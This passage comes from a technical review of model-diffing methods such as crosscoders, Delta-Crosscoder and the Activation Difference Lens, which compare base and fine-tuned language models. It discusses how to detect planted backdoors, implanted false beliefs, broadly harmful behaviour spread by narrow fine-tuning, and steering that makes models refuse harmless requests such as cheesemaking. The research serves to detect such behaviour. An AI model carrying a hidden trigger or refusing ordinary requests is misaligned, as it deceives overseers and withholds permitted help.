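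Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to locate a computation within a single model. Each latent was computed from the residual stream just before an MLP block, and had one decoder vector for that stream and another for the block's output. The relative norms of these two vectors divided the latents into three groups: those found only before the block, those found in both places, and those the block had newly computed. One of the new latents fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular". Its inputs were latents that each responded to particular words of this kind.

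### Chat templates

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and a role name shows whether the user or the model is speaking. The chat model learns these tokens during fine-tuning, but the base model has had little or no training on them. Both models must process the same tokens, so researchers have to decide whether to use the template even though the base model may not interpret it correctly.

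The open-source Gemma replication marked turns without the official template because that template often disrupted the base model. Its developers were unsure about this choice because they suspected that some chat-specific latents fire mainly on the special tokens.

Minder and colleagues used Gemma's official template and found that 40% of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder, or about 54 of 134, fired mainly on template tokens. Most of the latents with the lowest latent scaling ratios did too, in both the L1 and the BatchTopK crosscoder. So the latents that most clearly pass the test for being chat-specific often fire on tokens that are unfamiliar to the base model.

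Some of these latents could matter even if they only reflect the base model's lack of training on the template. Earlier studies that Minder and colleagues cite found that chat models use template tokens to collect a summary of the conversation, and much of the difference in behaviour between the two Gemma models also occurs at these tokens. For example, a latent for harmful requests can fire on the tokens that follow the user's message. The base model might represent the same concept on the harmful words but not carry it forward to the end of the turn. The chat-only label would then be correct for the template tokens, even though the base model also represents the concept.

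Hu and colleagues found further evidence that fine-tuned behaviour can depend on the template. In their adapter for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they identified 811 latents that fire at fixed positions in the template and 4,812 that promote words of hesitation. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. When they started from the hybrid model instead, adding only the template latents gave a frequency of 0.2, adding only the hesitation latents gave 1.5, and adding both restored it to 5.5.

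It's unclear how much the template changes the number of exclusive latents. Chat-only latents made up 1.6% of the replication's dictionary and 4.3% of the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, who suggest that the replication may have had fewer because it used no template and a smaller dictionary. Without the template, a latent could also fire on another token instead of disappearing. The replication found a chat-only latent that fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies, where a template token would normally be.

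For the two Llama pairs, Minder and colleagues replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and hash signs, because the Llama models had very different embeddings for the template tokens. The Gemma and Llama counts therefore come from differently formatted conversations.

### The mixture of texts

Most projects train on roughly equal amounts of web text and chat conversations. The proportions can affect the labels because a decoder vector is an average over the tokens on which its latent fires. Suppose a concept is equally common in both kinds of text. The chat model represents it at strength 1 everywhere, but the base model does so only on web pages. If a single latent with an activation of 1 covers all these tokens, the best base decoder norm equals the share of them that comes from web pages:

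| Share of conversations in the text | Base norm | Chat norm | Δnorm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | shared |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | none |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | chat-only |

The models are the same in every row. A crosscoder with a large enough dictionary could learn separate latents for the two situations, but the mixture of training text would still determine how much each latent reduces the loss, and therefore whether the dictionary includes it.

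In the only direct measurement of the training text's effect, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found about 20% fewer exclusive latents without chat transcripts. Most of the exclusive latents therefore didn't depend on transcripts, though the total doesn't show whether the remaining latents were the same ones as before. Some may also have been falsely labeled exclusive because of the L1 penalty. The text could matter more near the top of a model, since the two versions of Gemma 2 9B differed there on instruction prompts but not on web text.

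Who wrote the conversations may also matter. Minder and colleagues used a public collection of chats in which other models had written the replies, and they note that these replies are unlike what Gemma's chat model would write. Hu and colleagues may have seen an effect of such a mismatch when they trained all their adapters on text written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The adapters for QwQ-32B nearly matched its accuracy on reasoning tests, but those for the smaller model fell short. Fine-tuning the smaller model's MLP weights directly on the same text left a similar gap, which suggests that the text was responsible.

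### Concepts that never occur in the text

A crosscoder can't learn a latent for a concept that is never active in the training text. The loss is an average over the training tokens, so a latent that fires on none of them can't reduce it. The least-squares formula for such a latent's decoder vector gives 0/0, which means the training text doesn't determine the vector.

Very rare concepts have nearly the same problem. A concept that occurs once in 20 million tokens would appear only about ten times in a training set of 200 million. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, a latent usually counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, so this concept's latent would often count as dead between occurrences, and the auxiliary loss would then repurpose it.

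The training text matters most when a researcher is looking for a hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, and the crosscoder's training text doesn't contain that phrase, the fine-tuned model may process every token in the text much as the base model does. Finding no exclusive latent for the behaviour would then be only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The training text doesn't always need to include the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues normally included it when they had it, but leaving it out didn't qualitatively change their results. They also trained their modified crosscoder on replies written by the base and fine-tuned models, and many of the behaviours they studied appear well outside the topic of the fine-tuning data. A behaviour that depends on a secret phrase would be much less likely to appear in those replies.

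## Whether exclusive latents account for the changed behaviour

A latent can point in a direction that the base model lacks and still have little effect on the chat model's output. To measure the effect of such latents, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and checked how much closer its predictions came to the chat model's.

### Adding latents to the base model's activations

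The test uses the two Gemma 2 2B models and works as follows at each token of a conversation:

1. Run the base model up to layer 13 and take its activation vector xᵇ.
2. Choose a set of latents and add their chat decoder vectors, each multiplied by the latent's activation: xᵇ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᶠ, summing over the chosen set.
3. Put the result into the chat model in place of its own vector at layer 13, and run the chat model's remaining layers.
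4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

The chat model still has to run normally as well, because the crosscoder's encoder needs both models' activations to compute fᵢ.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(t) is the hybrid's probability for token t and q(t) is the chat model's, then

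KL = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The KL divergence is zero when the chat model and the hybrid give every token the same probability. Suppose the chat model gives a probability of 0.8 to "I" and 0.2 to "The", while the hybrid gives 0.5 to each. The KL divergence is then 0.22. If adding some latents moves the hybrid's probabilities halfway to the chat model's, to 0.65 and 0.35, the divergence falls to 0.06, a reduction of 73%. The percentages below therefore tend to be larger than the fraction of the distance that the predictions moved.

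Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public collection and replies written by Gemma's chat model. They averaged the divergence over whole replies and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens of each reply. The hybrid predicted each next token of these fixed replies rather than writing its own.

The hybrid also has the chat model's upper layers from the start, so the gap includes only the part of fine-tuning's effect that passes through layer 13, not what the upper layers do differently on their own. Some behaviour depends on those layers. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's a few at a time. When asked who had trained it, the partly converted model named OpenAI, and it gave the correct answer, Google, only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to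 25.

### The whole dictionary and its error

The difference between the two models' activations has two parts. Writing ε for the part of an activation vector that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct,

xᶠ − xᵇ = (x̂ᶠ − x̂ᵇ) + (εᶠ − εᵇ)

Adding the first part to the base activation tests what all the latents capture together. Adding the second tests what the dictionary misses.

With all the latents, both the L1 and the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% on the second to tenth tokens, where the divergence was more than three times as large as over full replies. Earlier work also showed that base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply.

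On the early tokens, the reconstruction error closed less than half as much of the gap as the latents did, but over full replies it closed slightly more. So even a complete account of every latent would leave out at least as much of the behavioural difference over a long reply as it covered.

The two parts can each close about 60% of the gap because KL divergence doesn't fall in proportion to how much of the change is made. In the two-token example, either half of the change would close 73% of the gap if it were made first.

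### Norms against latent scaling

To test the labels, Minder and colleagues again compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm. They ranked each group twice, once by Δnorm and once by the two latent scaling ratios combined. For each ranking, they added either the more chat-specific half (1,588 latents) or the less specific half.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the higher Δnorm closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. The higher half made up about 2% of the dictionary but closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary did. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δnorm closed no more of the gap than the other half, and sometimes less. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling did identify the half that closed more of the gap, and on the early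 tokens that half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

The L1 ranking also failed when the test was repeated on 700,000 tokens from the chat collection used to train the crosscoder. Gemma didn't write the replies in that collection, but the larger sample gave much narrower confidence intervals.

The comparison was easier for BatchTopK in one respect, because its ranking covered a wider range of scores. All the L1 latents had a Δnorm between 0.9 and 1, but only 134 of the BatchTopK latents did. The L1 result shows that the order of the norms within the chat-only group is uninformative, but it doesn't test whether that group as a whole matters more than the shared latents.

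The formula in step 2 may also have exaggerated the contrast, because it adds a latent's full chat vector without removing what the base activation already contains. At a Δnorm of 0.8, the base decoder vector is 40% as long as the chat one, so the hybrid could contain the concept at up to 1.4 times its proper strength. The overshoot is larger for latents with a lower Δnorm, which may partly explain why the lower half closed only 6%.

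The 50% can't be attributed to the exclusive latents alone either. The upper half included all 134 of them, but also 1,454 latents that fall short of the chat-only cutoff. Dumas, Minder and Nanda got a closer estimate by using latent scaling to select crosscoder latents with a ratio below 0.3 or below 0.6. Either selection closed only about 10–20% of the gap.

### Why the same total comes from different latents

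The two crosscoders capture equally much because the total depends only on how well they reconstruct the activations. Leaving out the constant vectors, the difference between the reconstructions is

x̂ᶠ − x̂ᵇ = Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᶠ − dᵢᵇ)

Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with activation f and direction d. A shared latent adds f(d − d) = 0 to the difference between the chat and base reconstructions. If an L1 crosscoder splits the concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent, the first adds fd and the second subtracts fd, so the split doesn't change that difference when the whole dictionary is included.

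The ranking test adds the chat-only latent without its base-only partner, so the hybrid gets a second copy of a concept that the base activation already contained. A group with many such latents can't bring the hybrid's predictions much closer to the chat model's. BatchTopK discourages splitting a concept into such a pair, so concepts that are the same in both models tend to stay in shared latents, and the latents with unequal norms account for more of the difference between the models.

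Complete shrinkage is less of a problem for this test. In the earlier example, the penalty left a latent with a decoder norm of 0.7 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model, although the base model had the concept at strength 0.3. Adding the latent to the base activation gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the fine-tuned model's strength, so the latent helps even though its exclusive label is false. Closing the KL gap is therefore evidence that a latent carries part of the difference in behaviour, but not that its concept is new.

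### Replacing only the template tokens

Many chat-only latents fire mainly on chat-template tokens, so Minder and colleagues tried a simpler replacement that involved no latents. They used the chat model's activation vector at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else.

Using the chat model's activations at only the handful of template tokens left a KL divergence of 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over full replies. This was as good as or slightly better than adding the best half of the latents (1,588) at every position. Changing the template tokens can affect the reply because attention in the upper layers carries information forward from them. All these comparisons leave out the first token of the reply, because the chat model predicts it at the last template token, where the hybrid would have exactly the right activation.

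If the best half of the latents left about 50% of the gap on the early tokens, the full gap there was about 1. The gap over full replies would have been less than about a third as large, so replacing the template tokens closed perhaps a third of it at most. The template seems to matter most for how a reply begins.

The replacement also includes everything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct at those tokens. It shows where much of the difference is, but not that the template latents account for it.

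### What some chat-only latents respond to

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder. For each one, they read passages at several levels of activation, guessed what the latent responded to, and tried the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. Pairs of similar prompts give the clearest evidence:

| What the latent responds to | Prompt that activates it | Contrasting prompt |
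|---|---|---|
| False information from the user | the Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | how to build a bomb (75.8) | a hostile remark about French people (0) |
| Stereotypes | a hostile remark about French people (47.9) | how to build a bomb (0) |
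| Information the model can't access | the current gold price (52.4) | what determines the gold price (0) |

The latents for harmful instructions and for stereotypes suggest that the chat model has separate representations for different reasons to refuse. A more general latent fired on both kinds of prompt. Another fired after the model had refused, including once when it had refused to say where Paris is, so this latent appears to track the refusal itself rather than the harm in the request.

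These latents are selected examples, and a few prompts can't rule out other explanations, but the contrasts are sharp. The Eiffel Tower prompts, for example, differ only in the place name, so a latent that responded to landmarks or to statements about location would have fired on both.

Steering tests whether a latent can change behaviour. Minder and colleagues added a latent's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations at layer 13 while it read the prompt:

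xᶠ + α m dᵢᶠ

Here m is the highest activation they observed for the latent, and α sets the strength. The prompt was "How do I make cheese?" They did not change the activations while the model wrote its reply.

With the latent for harmful instructions at α = 1, the model first declined to explain how to make cheese at home, citing the need for equipment and safety precautions, but then gave an answer. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes are harmful before answering the question about cheese. The stereotype latent worked best at α = 5, five times the highest activation seen in real text, so that result is weaker evidence of what the latent does in normal use.

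The different warnings match the latents' descriptions and so support them. The steering results don't support the chat-only label, though, because a refusal latent shared by both models might have the same effect on the chat model.

### Autoencoders on the difference or on one model

A crosscoder's large reconstruction error is partly a result of what it optimizes. With squared errors, its reconstruction loss can be rewritten as

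‖εᵇ‖² + ‖εᶠ‖² = ½ ‖εᶠ + εᵇ‖² + ½ ‖εᶠ − εᵇ‖²

The first term measures errors in what the two models have in common, and the second measures errors in the difference between them. When fine-tuning changes activations only moderately, the common part is much larger, so training can reduce the loss most by using latents to represent it.

A difference autoencoder is an ordinary SAE trained on xᶠ − xᵇ, the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Each latent has one activation and one decoder vector, so there is no norm ratio. A concept that both models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so no latent has to represent it. At equal dictionary size, a difference autoencoder has half as many weights as a crosscoder, though researchers still have to collect activations from both models.

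Dumas, Minder and Nanda trained one on layer 13 of the two Gemma models, along with an SAE on the chat model alone. Both used BatchTopK. They then repeated the KL test, using latent scaling to select the latents most specific to the chat model:

| Dictionary | All latents | Reconstruction error | Ratio below 0.6 | Ratio below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
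| SAE on the chat model | not reported | not reported | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Difference autoencoder | 88% | 30% | about 60% | over 40% |
| Difference autoencoder, 2,304 latents | 82% | not reported | 55% | 37% |

The percentages are shares of the KL gap closed. The difference autoencoder had many more latents below each threshold than the crosscoder, which could have explained its advantage. The small version in the last row was a check on this. It still did far better than the crosscoder, with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation vector, and about 11 million weights, against about 680 million in the crosscoder.

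The KL test suits a difference autoencoder because the quantity added to the base activation is the one the autoencoder learns to reconstruct. Explaining a change in behaviour requires that quantity, so the advantage is real for this purpose. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap while leaving 18% of the variance in the activation difference unexplained, and Dumas, Minder and Nanda suggest that some of this difference is noise with no effect on behaviour.

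Some support comes from a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, with a planted backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports an isolation score of 0.40 for the best latent of a difference autoencoder, the highest its scoring rule allows, and about 0.01 for an L1 crosscoder. Both were trained on only 250,000 tokens.

The subtraction also discards information. If a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model, the difference is 0.4 along its direction. A concept with strength 0.4 in the chat model that is absent from the base model gives the same difference. A difference autoencoder can't distinguish the two cases by itself, but latent scaling on both models' activations can, since the ratio of base to chat strength is 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second.

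Another weakness of the SAE on the chat model is that it describes everything in that model, changed or not. It also handles old concepts in new contexts poorly, because it uses one latent for both the old and new uses, while a crosscoder can use a separate latent for the new ones. However, the chat-specific latents of both the SAE and the difference autoencoder fired about as often as their other latents, whereas those of crosscoders fired more often than the rest.

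### Transcoder adapters

All of these dictionaries describe activations at one layer. The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues cover every layer, starting from the reasoning model with its base model's MLP weights. If h is the residual stream just before an MLP block and T is the sparse adapter beside that block, the layer's output becomes

h + MLPᵇ(h) + T(h)

Training pushes this combined model to match the fine-tuned model's activations and final predictions, with an L1 penalty on T. The base model's block supplies all the unchanged computation, so every latent in T corresponds to a difference between the models. Each latent has only one decoder vector, so complete shrinkage can't create a false exclusive label.

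Most of the difference between the base and reasoning models can be captured with few latents active per token. Hu and colleagues trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with 0.1 to 10 active latents per token, compared with 20 to 200 in typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the MLP weights directly, with no sparsity, reduced it to 8.5%.

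These models can also write complete answers thousands of tokens long, which is a harder test than predicting the next token of a finished reply. However, with 1.4 latents active per token, about 8% of their answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

When Hu and colleagues removed the 5,623 latents they had linked to hesitation and to the template, answers on one set of competition problems shrank from about 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Suppressing the same latents in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger drop in accuracy. These results tie a limited set of fine-tuned latents to a specific behaviour more directly than the crosscoder experiments do.

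Most of the adapter's latents had no obvious connection with reasoning. A language model classified about 48% of them as ordinary language latents, for punctuation or common words, 37% as related to technical content, and only 9% as related to distinctive habits of reasoning models. Yet removing the 9% changed predictions about as much as removing the ordinary language group, which was five times as large. Researchers still have to work out which latents matter, even when all of them are specific to fine-tuning.

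Training an adapter takes far more computation than training a Gemma crosscoder at one layer, which took 10 GPU-hours. Each 7-billion-parameter adapter took about four and a half days on two A100s, or 216 GPU-hours, and each 32-billion-parameter one took over eight days on three of the newer H200s. But Hu and colleagues estimate that training crosscoders for all 28 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 40% as much computation as the adapter at the same dictionary size, and nearly as much as the adapter with the larger dictionaries that other researchers have used on similar models.

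Adapter latents are specific to fine-tuning by construction, but in a narrower sense than an exclusive label is supposed to convey. An adapter latent marks text on which an MLP block's output changed. The change could be a new computation or a slight rotation or rescaling of the old output, and the base model may already have represented the concept involved. For hesitation, the latents that promote "wait" seemed to draw mostly on what the base model already computed.

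## Small changes that the standard crosscoder misses

Chat-tuning changes a model in many ways at once. Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic or behaviour, changes its activations far less than chat-tuning does, and a standard crosscoder often has no useful latent for the change. The effect on behaviour can still be serious. Some of the models that Kassem and colleagues studied were trained only to give reckless advice on one subject, such as money or medicine, but became harmful on other subjects too.

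One difficulty is that fine-tuning can change the activations very little. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the difference between the backdoored model and its base accounted for less than 1% of the activation variance at layer 14 of 32, and about 5% at layer 26. Kassem and colleagues' crosscoders left roughly 20–30% of the variance unexplained. A crosscoder could therefore miss a change of this size completely and still seem as accurate as usual.

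The crosscoder is also less likely to learn a latent for a small change, because that latent would reduce the loss very little. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models, and fine-tuning adds a new direction with strength 0.2 to the fine-tuned model. Each time it fires, a latent for the shared concept can remove a squared error of 1 from each model, or 2 in total, while a latent for the new direction can remove only 0.2² = 0.04. If the shared concept is also ten times as common, its latent reduces the loss 500 times as much. This adds to BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents and may be one reason it found no exclusive latents in the medical and reasoning pairs.

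A shared latent can also absorb the change. Suppose the original model represents baking along (1, 0) and fine-tuning shifts this to (1, 0.2). One latent with these two decoder vectors reconstructs both representations exactly. Its relative decoder norm is 0.505 and the cosine similarity of its vectors is 0.98, so it looks like any other shared latent even though it captures the entire change.

### How Delta-Crosscoder works

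Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to find these small changes. It is a BatchTopK crosscoder that reserves 20% of its latents for what the models share and leaves the other 80% free to differ. The two groups have separate activation budgets, so common concepts don't use up the activations that a rare change needs. The published settings give a base budget of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents, which suggests that about 400 shared latents and 200 free ones are active per token. Since there are four times as many free latents as shared ones, an average shared latent would fire eight times as often as a free one.

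Training also includes a delta loss, which measures how well the free latents explain the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = ‖(xᶠ − xᵇ) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᶠ − dᵢᵇ)‖², summing over the free latents only

Leaving the shared latents out of the sum is called masking. In the baking example, the models differ by (0, 0.2). Masked latents can't account for this difference, so the loss stays at 0.2² = 0.04 until a free latent accounts for it.

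The last change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues drew 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. They then ran both models on all the prompts and replies. The fine-tuned model's replies are more likely to contain the new behaviour, so they should increase the difference that the crosscoder must capture. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

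It is unclear how much the delta loss, the masking and the new texts each contribute, because Kassem and colleagues report no experiment that removes them one at a time. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005. If the shared latents use one decoder vector for both models, they cancel in the difference, and the delta loss equals ‖εᶠ − εᵇ‖², the error in the difference between the two reconstructions. The ordinary reconstruction loss already includes this term with a weight of ½, so the delta loss would raise its weight by 1%. The real effect may be larger, because the two losses may use different scales. They also found that the delta loss dominated training at higher weights.

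### Ten models with a known change

They tested the method on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour. The original model was usually a chat model rather than a pretrained base. There were ten organisms of four kinds:

- Six models learned from bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B and three from Qwen 2.5 7B.
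- Two Llama models learned false claims from invented documents. One claim was about baking and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One Gemma 2 9B model learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- One Qwen 2.5 7B model learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers.

Kassem and colleagues call the model with the false claims "Llama 3.2 8B", but its dictionary had 10,240 latents at an expansion factor of 5. This implies an activation vector of 2,048 numbers, which matches the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

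They used the relative decoder norm only to shortlist latents. They ranked the free latents by it, without setting a cutoff, and took the three most extreme for each organism. They then added each latent's decoder vector to the activations of both the fine-tuned and the original model, or subtracted it, while the models answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" They also read the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. A method succeeded on an organism if at least one of its shortlisted latents passed these checks.

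For comparison, they trained a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two standard BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents per token:

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hints about "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False claim about Kansas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
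| False baking advice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of 5 for the smaller BatchTopK budget comes from counting the organisms that Kassem and colleagues name in their results. Elsewhere they give the total as 4. One number must be wrong, but Delta-Crosscoder leads by a wide margin either way.

The ten organisms are a small sample, and they are not independent tests. Every method other than Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all three Qwen bad-advice models and failed on all three Llama ones, so three of the four organisms that only Delta-Crosscoder solved are Llama bad-advice models.

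### A false belief about baking

Researchers created the baking organism by training a model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, full of wrong advice about cakes. One false claim was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F.

One latent accounted for most of the effect. It fired most strongly on words including "cake", "temperature", "butter" and "450". When Kassem and colleagues added its decoder vector while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated prompts, the model began to talk about oven temperatures and cooling. The original model correctly rejected the claim about 450°F, but accepted it when they added the same vector. Subtracting the vector restored the correct answer.

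This is better evidence than the list of words, because an ordinary latent for baking might also fire on "cake" and "butter" without making a model accept a false temperature. But it doesn't show that the original model lacked the direction. The original model's upper layers responded to the vector much as the fine-tuned model's did, so they could already use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns more generally that even if a latent seems absent from the original model, the model may still have a representation that could steer it toward the behaviour.

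The crosscoder with designated shared latents had no working latent for this organism, while the other design found the change. Both explained 72.65% of the variance, so comparing their reconstruction quality would not show that only one had found it.

### A preference learned from numbers

The organism that prefers cats gave the weakest results. Its training data contained only number sequences generated by a model that preferred cats. Acquiring a preference from such unrelated data is known as subliminal learning. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the original model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

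Direct questions worked better. When Kassem and colleagues subtracted the latent's vector from the fine-tuned model and asked for its favourite animal, the model no longer mentioned cats and replied that it had no favourite. Adding the vector to the original model made it express affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The latent fired most strongly on words about cats and on numbers like those in the training data, which links it to this fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues count this model organism as a success, but the steering results are better evidence that the latent represents liking animals than that it represents preferring cats.

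### False positives and the identical-models control

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared latents. They count an organism as a false positive when a method found no working latent for it, which most readers would call a miss. The term usually means a latent that the method selects but that has nothing to do with the new behaviour. They say that in most organisms only the highest-ranked of the three shortlisted latents affected the behaviour, so a large share of the shortlist was false positives in the usual sense, though steering the latents revealed this.

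The control with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is more relevant. The free latents all scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering or reading checks. But this was an easy test, because identical copies have no difference for the delta loss to fit.

Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, show that passing this control does not guarantee that latents with extreme norm scores result from fine-tuning or affect the fine-tuned behaviour. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. In the control, where both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of their 12 crosscoders had an extreme latent. The real pair of models did have such latents, and similar ones appeared when they repeated the training with other random seeds. But removing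 them affected the mathematical behaviour no more detectably than removing random latents of matching size. A systematic difference in the inputs is also enough to produce extreme latents. When the same base model read different halves of the text on the two sides, the crosscoders had 50–200 times as many as for the real pair.

A stronger control would train a Delta-Crosscoder on two runs of the same fine-tuning, which would show how high latents score when both models have learned the same behaviour. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same 900 function-calling examples, changing only the random seed. They recorded which SAE latents tended to fire together and measured how much this pattern differed between models. The fine-tuned models were 0.057–0.061 from the original and 0.034–0.038 from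 each other. Much of what separates a fine-tuned model from its original could therefore be specific to one run.

### Scores close to one half

Kassem and colleagues repeated the training for the Kansas claim and bad advice, this time without the fine-tuning data, and found latents with similar effects. They did not repeat it for the baking organism.

The scores in this experiment were surprisingly moderate. The most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of "52.5", presumably 0.525 on the usual scale. They describe this as comparable to the result with the fine-tuning data. At 0.525, the longer decoder vector exceeds the shorter one by only about 10%. The latent's Δnorm would be 0.55, well inside the range that Minder and colleagues label as shared, so a cutoff for exclusive latents would have discarded the latent that mattered most.

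The angles between the decoder vectors were much larger than you would expect from their norms. Their cosine similarities centred on about 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees. The difference between two unit vectors at this angle has a length of 1.26, so most of a latent's contribution to the delta loss could come from the angle. Ranking latents by the length of the difference between their decoder vectors might therefore work better than ranking them by relative norm, but Kassem and colleagues don't report testing this.

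Steering was also less reliable without the fine-tuning data. Subtracting the main latent's vector should have suppressed the false claim in the model with the Kansas claim, but the model still produced it. In the original model, adding the vector led the model to accept the claim and subtracting it led the model to reject it, as expected.

Dictionary size made less difference. Raising the expansion factor from 5 to 32 gave about 114,000 latents and left the distribution of scores much the same. The smaller dictionary was enough to find the change, with one or two main latents, but the larger one described it in more detail, with about six related latents for separate kinds of harmful behaviour. Each of the six passed the steering test.

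### The Activation Difference Lens

Researchers can often identify a narrow change without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and subtract their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
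2. Average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Convert each average into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and seeing which word comes out.
4. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, and read the replies.

For the baking organism, the words included "culinary", and the steered replies turned into recipes, although the web texts had nothing to do with baking. The researchers gave such results to GPT-5, acting as an investigator, and a second model graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that it had identified the broad topic. Across 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the results were:

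| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No lens results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A narrow change is also not always rare, because these traces of it appear at the start of almost any text. A crosscoder's constant vectors can absorb a shift that is the same at every token, so the latents could miss this part of the change because it is too common.

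Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the lens's best published result on each kind of organism. A language model graded the latents based on five passages that activated them most and two steered replies. The two methods scored about the same on bad advice and false claims, both got perfect scores on the word "gold", and the lens scored higher on the preference for cats.

They argue that Delta-Crosscoder has an advantage because the lens relies on an investigator that questions the models repeatedly. But the lens identified the broad topic of 82% of its organisms without any questioning. The comparison may also favour Delta-Crosscoder because its training text normally included the fine-tuning data, which the lens never uses. The five passages could therefore have come from that data. The lens also takes far less compute, since it needs only 50,000 activation vectors from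 each model.

A dictionary offers more detail. In the model organisms trained on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder separated two effects that a single average would mix. One latent increased harmful advice, and the other controlled refusals. Adding the second latent's vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The lens is the better first step for finding out what a narrow fine-tune was about, but Delta-Crosscoder is more useful for studying the parts of the change.

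### How far the results carry over

Kassem and colleagues trained the competing crosscoders themselves and defined what counted as success. Their comparison includes no results for difference autoencoders or for Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated design, which reserves latents for each model alone. No outside group appears to have published a replication of Delta-Crosscoder.

The closest independent evidence comes from *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026), which tested the dedicated design on Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Strengthening a single reserved latent raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. With a standard crosscoder, strengthening two latents raised it by 57.5 points, and the largest gain was 70 points, with 33 latents. These differences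 are within the margin of error because each test used only 40 prompts. The standard crosscoder also captured the change, though reserving latents seems to have concentrated it in fewer of them.

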